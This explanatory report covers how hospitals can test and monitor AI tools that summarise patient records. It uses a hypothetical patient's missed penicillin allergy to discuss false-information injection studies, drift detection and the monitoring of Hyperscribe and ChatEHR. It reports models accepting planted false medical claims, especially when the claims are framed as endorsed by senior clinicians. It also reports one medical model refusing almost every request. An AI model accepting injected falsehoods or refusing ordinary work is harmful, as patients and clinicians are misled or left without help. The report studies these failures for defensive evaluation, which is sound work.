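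A hospital can test for all this by changing one thing at a time. It could ask the same question in five ways, shuffle the notes while keeping their dates, or add 50 pages of routine observations. None of these changes should alter what the summary reports about Pike's allergies. Each version needs several runs, or the testers could mistake random variation for an effect of the change.

### False statements already in the record

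Researchers led by Mahmud Omar at Mount Sinai, a hospital group and medical school in New York, have run two large experiments on how models respond to false medical information. In the 2025 experiment, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, each invented case contained one fabricated term, such as a nonexistent disease, symptom or test. They ran the cases once without guidance and once with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

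Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) describes a test of six models on 300 physician-written cases, each containing a fabricated detail. On average, the models treated the detail as real in 66% of cases without a caution and 44% with one. GPT-4o did best, falling from 53% to 23%, while a distilled version of DeepSeek exceeded 80% without a caution. Lowering the temperature made little difference, which would be expected if the models were accepting the false detail consistently rather than by chance.

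The researchers called these errors hallucinations, but checking the claims in a patient's summary against the record would not catch them, because the false statements are in the record.

The second experiment, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026, used text closer to a hospital chart. Two physicians took real discharge notes from the MIMIC database and inserted one false recommendation into each. The researchers also used 140 health myths from public forums and a set of invented cases. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports more than 3.4 million runs across 20 models, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports more than a million prompts and nine models. The basic instruction told the models to identify incorrect or fabricated information.

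Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma and several trained specifically for medicine. They accepted the false advice in 46.1% of the discharge notes, compared with 8.9% of the forum posts. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Across all the material, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false statements and the much smaller Gemma-3-4b accepted more than 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

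The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% doesn't prove that clinical prose makes models more likely to accept false statements, because the statements differed as well as the style. Forum myths are often widely known, and a model may have been trained on articles that debunk them. The framing tests are better evidence because they changed only the words around each statement. Models accepted more false statements when the prompt said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt said that many people believed them.

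Newer models may do much better. In the 2026 study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) accepted more than 45% of false statements on average, while those above 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. But *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, by Manczak, Lin and colleagues, found that the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than GPT-4o, fell from 93.9% to 25.5% on medical questions when they added context in the style of retrieved documents. Evidently, a strong model can answer a question correctly on its own but get it wrong when the supplied text suggests a different answer.

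The closest thing to a retest from Mount Sinai is a September 2026 study of 20 models with downloadable parameters. It tested a slightly different problem, whether models would follow an unsafe clinical instruction. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that a short reminder to verify or escalate cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The cases were multiple choice, and the study did not include the closed commercial models that many hospitals buy. A hospital would have to repeat the false-detail tests on its own system to know how that system performs.

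Such tests should also include the kinds of errors found in real charts. A model can use medical knowledge to reject cold milk as a treatment for bleeding, but not to recognize that "no known allergies" is false for Pike, since the statement is true of many patients. It has to find the 2013 note and notice the conflict. Good results on invented diseases would therefore be weak evidence that the model would protect her.

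### How a copied error gains authority

Because Pike could not talk, the nurse's "no known allergies" may have meant only that nobody knew of any. A junior doctor copied it into the admission note, which the consultant signed, and the phrase then appeared in each day's progress note. By day nine it might appear 20 times under the names of six clinicians, none of whom asked Pike or her sister.

A model can treat these 20 entries as strong evidence against a single note from another hospital. Senior doctors also signed them, and the Mount Sinai framing tests suggest that models are more likely to accept a claim when a senior doctor endorses it. If a doctor pastes the model's summary into the chart, it becomes the 21st entry, and the next summary may draw on it.

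Software can partly prevent this by tracing repeated statements to their earliest source and counting them once. It should also label text that a model wrote, so that later summaries don't treat it as an independent observation. Pike's doctor would then see one hurried entry and one detailed description of a reaction, which is a much fairer account of the evidence.

### Ten summaries of one patient

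To measure consistency, a hospital runs the same request several times on the same frozen copy of a record and compares the results. Comparing the exact wording is easy but not very informative, because answers with different wording can both be correct, as with "Queens, New York" and "New York City" in the Feynman texts. Epic's tool produced identical text in only about a third of repeated pairs. Checking whether two answers mean the same thing is more useful, and checking whether they would lead to the same care is the most useful.

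Suppose the doctor's system writes ten summaries of Pike's stay on day nine, and no two have the same wording:

| What the summary reports about allergies | Number of summaries | Likely effect that morning |
|---|---|---|
| The 2013 reaction and its conflict with the allergy field | 4 | The team holds off on the penicillin |
| "Penicillin allergy", without the conflict | 2 | The team holds off on the penicillin |
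| "No known allergies" | 3 | The team may give the penicillin |
| Nothing | 1 | The team may give the penicillin |

Ten summaries make 45 possible pairs. No pair matches word for word. Ten pairs, or 22%, match in meaning (six from the first row, one from the second and three from the third). If the hospital counts only the effect on care, 21 pairs match, or 47%. Most importantly, four of the ten summaries give no warning, so a doctor who generates just one summary would have roughly a 40% chance of getting no warning.

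Ten runs give only a rough estimate. With four misses in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 12% to 74%. Even if all ten summaries had included the warning, the system could still be missing it in up to a quarter of runs. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a hospital would need about 300 runs without a miss. A hospital could do that for a few dangerous facts in a test chart, but not for every patient.

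Nordqvist gives a comparable figure from the September 2026 study. In 80.4% of groups of ten runs, all ten of the model's choices fell in the same category. Some of the other groups switched between safe and potentially harmful choices, so a single safe answer was weak evidence that the next would be safe.

Perfect consistency wouldn't make the system safe either. With a two-year window, all ten summaries might state "no known allergies". They would agree in meaning and in their effect on care, and all could lead to the same dangerous prescription. A hospital therefore has to compare the answers with the record as well as with each other.

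### Fixed settings, warnings and repeated runs

Low temperatures and other fixed settings are useful mainly for testing and investigation. If the same input always gives the same output, engineers can change one thing and see its effect, or reproduce what a doctor saw before an incident. This works only while the model stays the same, so the hospital should store each summary that a clinician opens. The bedside system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* uses a temperature of 0.2 and rejects any text with a number that it cannot trace to the input. This check would block an invented creatinine value, but it could miss the 1.9 from day 7 being reported as today's result.

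Warnings are easy to add, and they reduced errors in both Mount Sinai studies that tested them, but the error rate was still 44% in the 2025 experiment. A warning might also make a model treat correct facts as errors, so a hospital should test it on charts with no planted errors. For Pike, a specific instruction to report any conflict between the allergy field and the notes would probably help more than a general reminder that records can be wrong.

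With repeated sampling, the software generates several answers and compares them before the doctor sees anything. At Duke's median fee for a task over the whole record, five runs would cost about $7.55. A majority vote is reasonable for most details but risky for allergies. If only two of five summaries mentioned the 2013 reaction, the vote would discard the warning. For facts like this, one mention should make the software look for the source note and show it to the doctor. This will cause some false alarms, which a doctor can usually dismiss quickly by opening the source.

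The system can also abstain when the runs differ, by leaving out the disputed statement and giving the doctor the reason. It should leave out only that statement, because an intensive care doctor still needs the rest of the summary, and a tool that refuses as often as MediPhi did is useless. Comparing runs also misses some errors. An error that the model makes in every run produces no difference between them, and one that it makes in 5% of runs will appear in at least one of five runs only 23% of the time.

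Sometimes the best remedy is to stop using the model for a task. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, developers at several Taiwanese hospitals found that their model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. They tightened the instructions and had nurses confirm every note, but still judged the remaining risk unacceptable. The system now displays vital signs directly from the record. An intensive care unit could do the same with infusion rates and laboratory values. Displaying the allergy field alone would not be enough for Pike, because the field is wrong. The screen would have to show the 2013 note beside it.

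## Detecting changes over time

Suppose a hospital has run its summary tool 300 times on Doreen Pike's chart and knows how often the tool leaves out the 2013 allergy note. That result applies only to the model, instruction and search method used in those runs, and any of these could change the following week. Long before language models, hospitals had to deal with drift in software that predicts a single outcome from a patient's data.

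### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression formula with static coefficients, so the weight of each measurement stayed the same even when the patient population changed.

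*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the daily percentage of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% three weeks before their health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients and could explain the higher percentage, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

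The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct, but it does show that a model's output can change a lot within weeks even when nobody has altered the model. The nurses noticed the change because alerts interrupt their work. A summary tool that starts leaving out old allergy notes doesn't interrupt anyone, so a hospital can't count on complaints to reveal the problem.

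Another well-known result about this model reflects a difference in measurement rather than drift. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 76–83%, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Michigan researchers measured 63% on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, while the researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after treatment had begun. To detect drift, a hospital needs two measurements made in the same way, so it can't use a vendor's advertised figure as the first.

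Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let each hospital tune it on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37, so a threshold that works at one hospital could be badly wrong at another.

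After switching, the four health systems also kept the old version running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of the new model with any change in the patients. The same method would work well for language models.

### What can change around a language model

A sepsis model is fitted to past patients, and it tends to get worse as new patients differ from them. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this doesn't apply to language models, because they weren't trained for one task in one population. They expect performance to vary, but not necessarily to decline. That seems right, but it makes monitoring harder, since a hospital can't predict whether performance will improve or decline.

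There are also more things that can change:

| What changes | Example in intensive care | Whether the hospital can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's model version | A new version replaces the one that the hospital tested | Yes, if the vendor announces it |
| The vendor's servers and settings | The vendor runs a compressed copy of the model to save money | Rarely, without tests of its own |
| The instruction | A developer shortens the system prompt | Yes for its own text, often not for the vendor's |
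| Retrieval | The search covers two years of notes instead of all of them | Yes, if the hospital runs the search |
| Note templates | A new admission form fills in "no known allergies" by default | Yes, but the people who edit forms may not tell the people who run the model |
| Treatment protocols | The unit changes its first-choice antibiotic for pneumonia | Yes, with the same problem |
| Patients | A flu epidemic fills the unit with ventilated patients | Yes, from admissions data |
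| Users | Night doctors start asking for drug advice instead of summaries | Only if it keeps and reads the requests |

Changes to templates are easy to underestimate because they look clerical. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, describes a breast-screening AI whose recall rate tripled after a minor software update to the X-ray equipment slightly changed the images. The AI itself had not changed. A new admission form could similarly affect a summary tool's output by adding another 40 copies of a default phrase to the record.

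A model can also become outdated if it stays the same while medical knowledge changes, which Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) call knowledge staleness in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. This should matter less for summaries, which draw their facts from the chart, than for questions about treatment. They also describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models still ranked patients correctly by risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. One measure can therefore stay steady while another gets worse, so a hospital that tracks only unsupported claims could miss a rise in omissions.

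Guan and colleagues cite an older experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. That figure alone doesn't establish drift, because GPT-4 might have changed many of those answers if asked again the same afternoon. A test for drift has to compare the share of answers that change between months with the share that change between two runs on the same day.

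### Changes that the vendor doesn't announce

Vendors often let customers choose a fixed version of a model, but customers can't easily confirm that it stays fixed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which other software reaches a company's models. They requested one token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely candidates for that token. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers flagged a change only when the average moved far beyond its usual range.

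In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which several companies can host in different ways. Microsoft's Azure had two suspected changes across four endpoints, and OpenAI's own service had none across 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. Nobody confirmed the 37 changes, so the count is an estimate.

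The method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but it requires token probabilities, which providers revealed for only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through one large gateway. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way around this requirement, which is to find prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model then noticeably alters how often each token appears.

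*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that also uses only the model's text output. The monitor sends 800 very short requests, stores the distribution of answers as a fingerprint, and compares later fingerprints with it. In trials on a self-hosted model, it detected a new version, different serving software and a compressed copy at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at a commercial provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

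Even the small temperature change could matter to Pike, though nobody would notice its effect by reading a few summaries. In the earlier example, where "none" had a score of 2 and "amoxicillin" a score of 1, the chance of writing "amoxicillin" is 19% at a temperature of 0.7 and 16% at 0.6.

A fingerprint shows that something changed, but not whether summaries of intensive care charts got better or worse. It is best used as an easy way to tell when a proper retest is needed. Taking one requires direct access to the model, which a hospital may not have if the model is built into the record vendor's product.

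### Pooling tasks that share a capability

A hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks and have time to check only a few outputs from each. Kellogg and colleagues propose organizing the checks around capabilities that the tasks share, such as summarizing, extracting information or translating. In their example, a model summarizes hospital stays, drafts notes from recorded conversations, and writes discharge instructions for patients. Each task has a few omissions, too few to stand out. Grouping the omissions shows that the model drops information when its input exceeds a certain length, and one fix corrects the problem in all three tasks.

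The example is invented, and Kellogg and colleagues give no data or alarm thresholds, but simple arithmetic can test the idea. Suppose clinicians check 200 outputs a month from each of three tasks, and 2% normally have a serious omission. Each task should then show about four. Chance moves the count up and down, and the usual size of that movement is the standard deviation:

standard deviation = √(outputs × rate × (1 − rate))

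For 200 outputs at 2%, that is 1.98. For all 600 outputs together, it is 3.43.

| What happens | Worst single task | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks rise to 3.5% | 7 errors against 4 expected (1.5 standard deviations) | 21 against 12 (2.6) |
| One task rises to 3.5% | 7 against 4 (1.5) | 15 against 12 (0.9) |
| One task rises to 6% | 12 against 4 (4.0) | 20 against 12 (2.3) |

If nothing had changed, a task would still have seven or more errors in about 11% of months, so seven errors are weak evidence of a change. The pooled tasks would have 21 or more in only about 1% of months. Pooling therefore helps a lot when the fault is in something the tasks share. When only one task gets worse, pooling dilutes the signal, and in the last row it makes an obvious failure look doubtful.

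The choice of chart depends on where faults come from. A new model version could affect every task, while a changed template or a broken connection to the ventilators would probably affect one. Intensive care has many connections of its own, and its handover summaries may be the only task that uses them. A hospital could run both kinds of chart, but it would have more false alarms. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will still need individual monitoring.

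### Control charts and repeated looks

Factories have used control charts for about a century to separate real changes from chance. A hospital would plot the number of errors each month and draw one line at the usual level and another, the limit, three standard deviations above it. For a task with 200 outputs checked each month, the limit is just under 10, so ten or more errors raise an alarm. An unchanged system would trigger a false alarm about once in 11 years.

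Such a strict limit delays detection. If the omission rate rises to 3.5%, the count reaches ten in only about one month in six, so the hospital would take about six months on average to detect the increase. By then the tool might have produced thousands of summaries.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, reacts faster to small lasting changes because it remembers earlier months. Each month it adds the number of errors above some midpoint, here 5.5, and it never drops below zero:

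new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors this month − 5.5)

Suppose the error counts for five months are 7, 8, 6, 9 and 7. The ordinary chart gives no alarm because no count reaches ten, but the CUSUM rises to 1.5, 4.0, 4.5, 8.0 and then 9.5. The total is 37 errors, nearly four standard deviations above the expected 20. The hospital sets the CUSUM's alarm level by simulating how often an unchanged system would reach it.

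Drift is common but not inevitable, even in the older kind of model, so a chart with no violations can mean that performance is stable. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a blood-culture prediction tool at one hospital for a year from October 2021. The charts showed no violations, although COVID-19 protocols changed almost monthly and 328 patients had a disease that was absent from the tool's training data.

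Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if a hospital runs it once. If the hospital runs it on new data every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 20 monitoring charts, each tested monthly, the hospital should expect 12 false alarms a year, and staff will start to ignore them.

Sequential tests are designed for data that are checked repeatedly. One kind works like a bet that starts with a stake of 1. To test whether the omission rate has risen from 2% to 3.5%, the software multiplies the stake by 1.75 (3.5 divided by 2) for every output with an omission, and by about 0.985 (96.5 divided by 98) for every output without one. If the true rate is still 2%, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the results are checked. Leshin and colleagues combine their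 fingerprints using a method from this family, based on what statisticians call e-values.

A month with seven omissions in 200 outputs multiplies the stake by about 2.6. At that rate, the stake passes 20 in the fourth month, or early in the second if three equally affected tasks are pooled. A month with four omissions reduces the stake to less than half. After six such months it would be below 0.01, and a real deterioration would take a long time to raise it again. Engineers can restart the bet periodically, but each restart adds a chance of a false alarm, so they have to raise the threshold.

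Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for tests with known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive. They propose that hospitals test separately whether the incoming data have changed and whether performance has dropped by more than a margin fixed in advance. Fixing the margin first stops a hospital from deciding after a bad month that the drop was acceptable.

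Dolin and colleagues limit their argument to predictive models and explicitly exclude language models. Part of it still applies to language models, since a clinician's verdict on a summary can serve as the label that such tests need. But collecting those verdicts takes clinicians a lot of time, as VeriFact showed, and a judge model that supplies them instead can also drift. Li and colleagues therefore recommend version tracking and periodic revalidation for judge models as well.

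Some errors should be investigated without waiting for statistical significance. A rise in misdated X-rays can wait for a statistical test, but a single summary that omits a documented collapse after penicillin is reason enough to investigate.

### Retesting on a reference set

Monthly checks find a problem after patients have been exposed to it. When the hospital knows a change is coming, it can rerun its reference set before the new version reaches the ward, as Stanford does after model updates. The records are the same each time, so a different mix of patients can't explain a change in the results. Each chart still needs several runs.

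An updated model can have a higher average score and still miss facts that the old version caught. Suppose the old version mentions every key fact in 180 of 200 test charts, and the new version does so in 184. The update may have fixed omissions for 14 charts and introduced them for ten others. Clinicians should read those ten before anyone approves the update. If the new version misses a drug reaction in one of them, the old version may be safer.

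A reference set is especially good at catching changes in retrieval. If a hospital cut its search window to two years, as Duke did, random checks of live summaries might take months to include a patient like Pike, and the reviewer would still have to know about a note from 2013 to notice the omission. Testing with a reference set that contains her chart would reveal the omission on the first run.

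### Hyperscribe's seven versions

The most detailed published example of repeated testing is that of Hyperscribe, a tool made by the record-system company Canvas Medical. It turns the audio of a consultation into updates to the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports how seven versions performed on the same 823 cases, of which 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients and 87 were synthetic.

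Twenty clinicians wrote scoring guides, or rubrics, for the cases. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, explain the procedure. A clinician read the case, compared three to five notes by different versions of the tool, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria for a good note and gave each one a weight. A language model scored notes against these criteria, judging how far each was met on a scale from 0 to 1:

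score = 100 × sum of (weight × how far the criterion is met) / sum of weights

The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score across three runs was higher than the worst note's highest score. For each case, two clinicians independently produced rubrics that met this test, giving 1,646 in total. Each version of the tool then wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models.

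| Version | Median score | Lowest quarter of scores falls below | Top quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% | 90.0% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% | 90.0% |
| More structured data format | 83.6% | 50.0% | 89.9% |
| Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% | 89.0% |
| Latest model versions | 94.7% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
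| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% | 100.0% |

The first three rounds of changes barely moved the median, which then rose by 11 points with the model update. The two later versions kept the gain, and routing simple steps to smaller models cut costs by an estimated 20–30%. The pattern suggests that the underlying model mattered more than anything the developers wrote around it, as Shah, Hines and colleagues conclude. This is slightly uncomfortable for a hospital, because a vendor usually controls the underlying model. The update helped here, but Canvas could not have known that without the retest.

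The improvement was also less even than it appears from the medians. The standard deviation fell only to about 28 points, from between 31 and 34. Since three-quarters of the scores were 80% or higher, a spread that wide means some notes still scored very badly.

Canvas Medical funded the work, and its employees and contractors designed and ran it. They selected rubrics on which the scoring model could reliably tell good notes from bad, and used 1,646 of the 5,797 that the clinicians had written. This makes the scoring look more dependable than it might be when the difference is subtle. These choices don't cast doubt on the jump, since the same scorer and rubrics applied to every version, but an outside group might have picked harder cases. The consultations were mostly in primary care, psychiatry and oncology. Only about 36 cases (4.4%) were high acuity, and none tested condensing weeks of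 notes, as an intensive care summary must.

Building the test set took 919 hours of clinicians' time, including training, but testing each version on it then cost only about $3,600 in computing. A language model could write a rubric for about $0.02, and in the later versions its rankings of notes agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians agreed with each other. Agreement between clinicians was low, though, at 0.38 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

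Canvas also collected 107 comments from users between September and December 2025. The share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, which is encouraging, but this is a share of comments, not of notes, and the number of notes behind them isn't known. The comments revealed problems that the reference set could not. Users complained that they couldn't stop a paused recording. The issues that needed longer investigation included data from one patient contaminating another's, with no clear cause, which a set that tests one case at a time would probably never show.

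### How a reference set goes stale

At least a quarter of the scores for Hyperscribe's last three versions were already 100%, so those notes had no room to improve. Shah, Hines and colleagues call this ceiling compression. As more scores approach the maximum, the evaluation set becomes worse at distinguishing two good versions, although it can still detect a version that is clearly worse.

The approved answers can also go out of date. If an intensive care unit adopts a new antibiotic protocol, an approved answer based on the old one becomes wrong, and a better model may lose points for not matching it. New devices and forms produce kinds of text that the old charts lack. Developers who choose changes by their score on one test set gradually fit the system to that set, and a public test set may end up in the training data of later models.

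A hospital can detect most changes over time by dividing its test set into two parts. One part stays fixed so that the hospital can compare this year's version of the model with last year's. The other gains new charts every few months, including any involved in an incident. Clinicians should put a review date on each approved answer. If the hospital changes the judge model that grades the summaries, it should also have the new judge grade the old version's stored summaries. Otherwise it can't tell whether the summaries improved or the new judge is more lenient.

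### What a small intensive care unit can detect

An intensive care unit has few patients, and its clinicians have little time to check summaries. Suppose they check 60 a month and normally find a serious omission in 2% of them, or about one. If four or more such summaries in a month set off an alarm, an unchanged system would set it off in about 3% of months. The alarm would have an 86% chance of going off in the first month if the omission rate rose to 10%, but only a 16% chance if it rose to 3.5%.

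A small unit can therefore detect a serious failure quickly, but not a slight decline in the tool's performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the omission rate from 2% to 3.5%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would need to check about 660 summaries. At 60 a month that takes 11 months, and by then the vendor may well have changed the model again. A month with no omissions would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

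These figures assume that the summaries are independent, but patients in intensive care stay for days or weeks. If the 60 summaries come from 12 patients, with five each, a chart that confuses the model may do so five times. Statisticians adjust for this with the correlation between errors in the same patient:

effective number = summaries / (1 + (summaries per patient − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between summaries from the same patient is 0.3, the 60 summaries provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. Checking one summary from each of 60 patients would provide more, but a small unit might not admit that many patients in a month.

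Units can get more data by working together. Kellogg and colleagues suggest a "monitoring commons" in which hospitals log their use in a standard way and share their findings. Ten similar units with the same tool could collect 600 checks in a month. As with pooling tasks, though, data from the other nine hospitals would dilute the signs of a fault in one hospital's record connection. The reference set doesn't depend on admissions, so running 40 charts ten times each can give 400 outputs in an afternoon, although they still represent only 40 patients.

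Software can also track measures of every summary without a clinician's help, such as its length, how many notes the search returned, and how often it mentions allergies. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* takes a related approach with MIMIC-IV, studying changes in the data as an early sign that an AI model's performance may change. A sudden drop in the number of notes per summary wouldn't prove that the summaries are wrong, but the unit could use it to decide where to focus its 60 checks.

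For the most dangerous omissions, a small unit has to act on single cases. If a doctor finds that Pike's summary left out the 2013 reaction, the next step is to run the same frozen chart several times on the current and previous versions to see whether the fault is new. This is possible only if the previous version is still available.

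## How a hospital monitors a model in daily use

To investigate a bad summary of a patient's stay, a hospital needs to know which notes the model received, which version wrote the summary, and who read it. Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off during the investigation. Stanford has published a detailed account of how it monitors ChatEHR. It opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, on 9 September 2025. In roughly three months, 1,075 people watched the training video and became routine users.

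### What ChatEHR logs

Every request that ChatEHR makes to a language model passes through one gateway, whichever company made the model. The hospital runs the gateway, so authorization, logging and monitoring happen in one place, as Stanford HAI explains. Each session's log contains the doctor's questions, the answers, the data sources and time range the doctor picked, and any rating. Dashboards show response times, errors and the amount of text processed.

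If Pike's summary left out the 2013 allergy note, an engineer could first check the time range the doctor had selected. If it covered only two years, the engineer would find the cause within minutes. If the doctor had selected Pike's whole history, the cause would be harder to find, because Shah and colleagues don't list a copy of the patient data in the log's contents, and Pike's chart would have changed by the time anyone looked.

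Even simple counts from a log can be mislabeled. Shah and colleagues define a session and a conversation as the same thing, but they report more than 23,000 sessions and, up to 1 December, only 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers. The 23,000 is therefore probably a count of questions or answers. The difference affects error rates. If 100 answers were dangerous, each in a different conversation, the rate would be 0.4% of answers but 0.6% of conversations.

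### System integrity, performance and impact

Stanford monitors all its AI tools for system integrity, performance and impact (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, 2025).

System integrity covers whether the software runs and gets its data. Most ChatEHR answers arrive within 20 seconds. Large records can take up to 50 seconds, and the software spends two-thirds of that time assembling the record. For some tools, engineers also periodically re-extract the data of a few reference patients and compare it with the stored originals. In intensive care, this comparison could reveal that the pharmacy system had stopped sending infusion rates, which a chart of response times would not show.

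Performance refers to whether the output is correct, and software can complete its tasks reliably while still producing wrong output. Shah, Hines and colleagues report that Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's documentation tool, finished 99.6% of its notes after retrying failed steps. That figure includes every finished note, whether or not its contents are correct.

Stanford monitors impact, meaning whether anyone benefits from the model, by tracking how often staff open or copy the output, what happens to the patients afterwards, and how much the model costs. The chat tool costs about $1,500 a month.

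The strands of monitoring are easiest to apply to Stanford's seven "automations", each of which runs a fixed instruction on a fixed selection of data. One looks for patients who might be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians agree with 81% of its suggestions. Another looks for infections after surgery. Stanford designed it to miss as few infections as possible and accepts the false alarms, so the target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of the cases it flags. Each automation needs its own threshold, because a 10% agreement rate is normal for the infection tool but would be a serious failure in the hospice tool.

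Agreement rates also don't account for patients an automation misses, because clinicians judge only the ones it flags. As a measure of impact, Stanford found that 20% of the patients clinicians confirmed as hospice candidates received a referral to inpatient hospice care.

Some of Stanford's seven automations have no performance figure. One of these screens patients for transfer to a less intensive site, replacing the manual review of about 120 charts a day. Stanford launched it before consistently collecting clinicians' verdicts. Impact figures are missing where staff can't easily observe what happens next. If a well-staffed academic hospital has these gaps, smaller ones probably have more.

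Testing before launch seems to have filtered out at least one weak tool. In a 2024 pilot, a model drafted shift summaries for nurses, the task closest to an intensive care handover. Only one-eighth of the drafts were usable, compared with two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries in an ear, nose and throat clinic.

### Why benchmarks were not enough for chat

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with known answers. Stanford used MedHELM, a collection of 37 benchmarks for medical work, to help choose its models. For an automation, Stanford can also build a reference set for the exact task.

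Doctors can ask the chat tool anything. Shah and colleagues grouped the logged queries into 849 clusters of medical tasks, and only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched a task in the MedHELM benchmark. A model can therefore score well on the benchmark without being tested on much of what doctors actually use it for.

Stanford instead uses its query log to decide what to check. Software sorts the queries by task, and the team builds checks for common tasks. The team checked summaries first and found the 2.33 unsupported claims per summary described earlier. The sorting is imperfect, since clinicians agreed with only 73.5% of the software's medical labels.

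The check also covers only a minority of the answers. Of the 2,387 answers in Stanford's 10% sample, 719 were summaries, and the other 1,668 got no claim check. If a doctor asked ChatEHR whether Pike had ever reacted to penicillin, the answer would probably go unchecked, although a mistake there could be more dangerous than most mistakes in a summary.

Timothy Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford, described in a conference talk how monitoring led his team to recommend retiring GPT-4o mini, one of three models behind ChatEHR. An automated report for August compared the models' hallucination rates, and GPT-4o mini, already old by then, had a much higher rate than the others. Keyes also said that when clinicians start to disagree more often with an automation, the data science team looks for a cause, such as a change in how staff write their notes.

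### Why ratings can't give an error rate

ChatEHR users can give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. About 5% of users do, which would be roughly 54 of the 1,075, and a third of their ratings are negative. Users choose which answers to rate, so the share of bad answers overall could be higher or lower than a third.

Suppose ChatEHR gives 10,000 answers, and users rate 2% of the good ones. The table shows three situations that produce the same share of negative ratings.

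| Answers that are actually bad | Chance that a user rates a bad answer | Thumbs down | Thumbs up | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 95 | 190 | 33% |
| 20% | 4% | 80 | 160 | 33% |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The first row describes users who complain readily, and the last row describes users who rarely notice a bad answer. The last case is quite plausible for omissions like the one in Pike's case.

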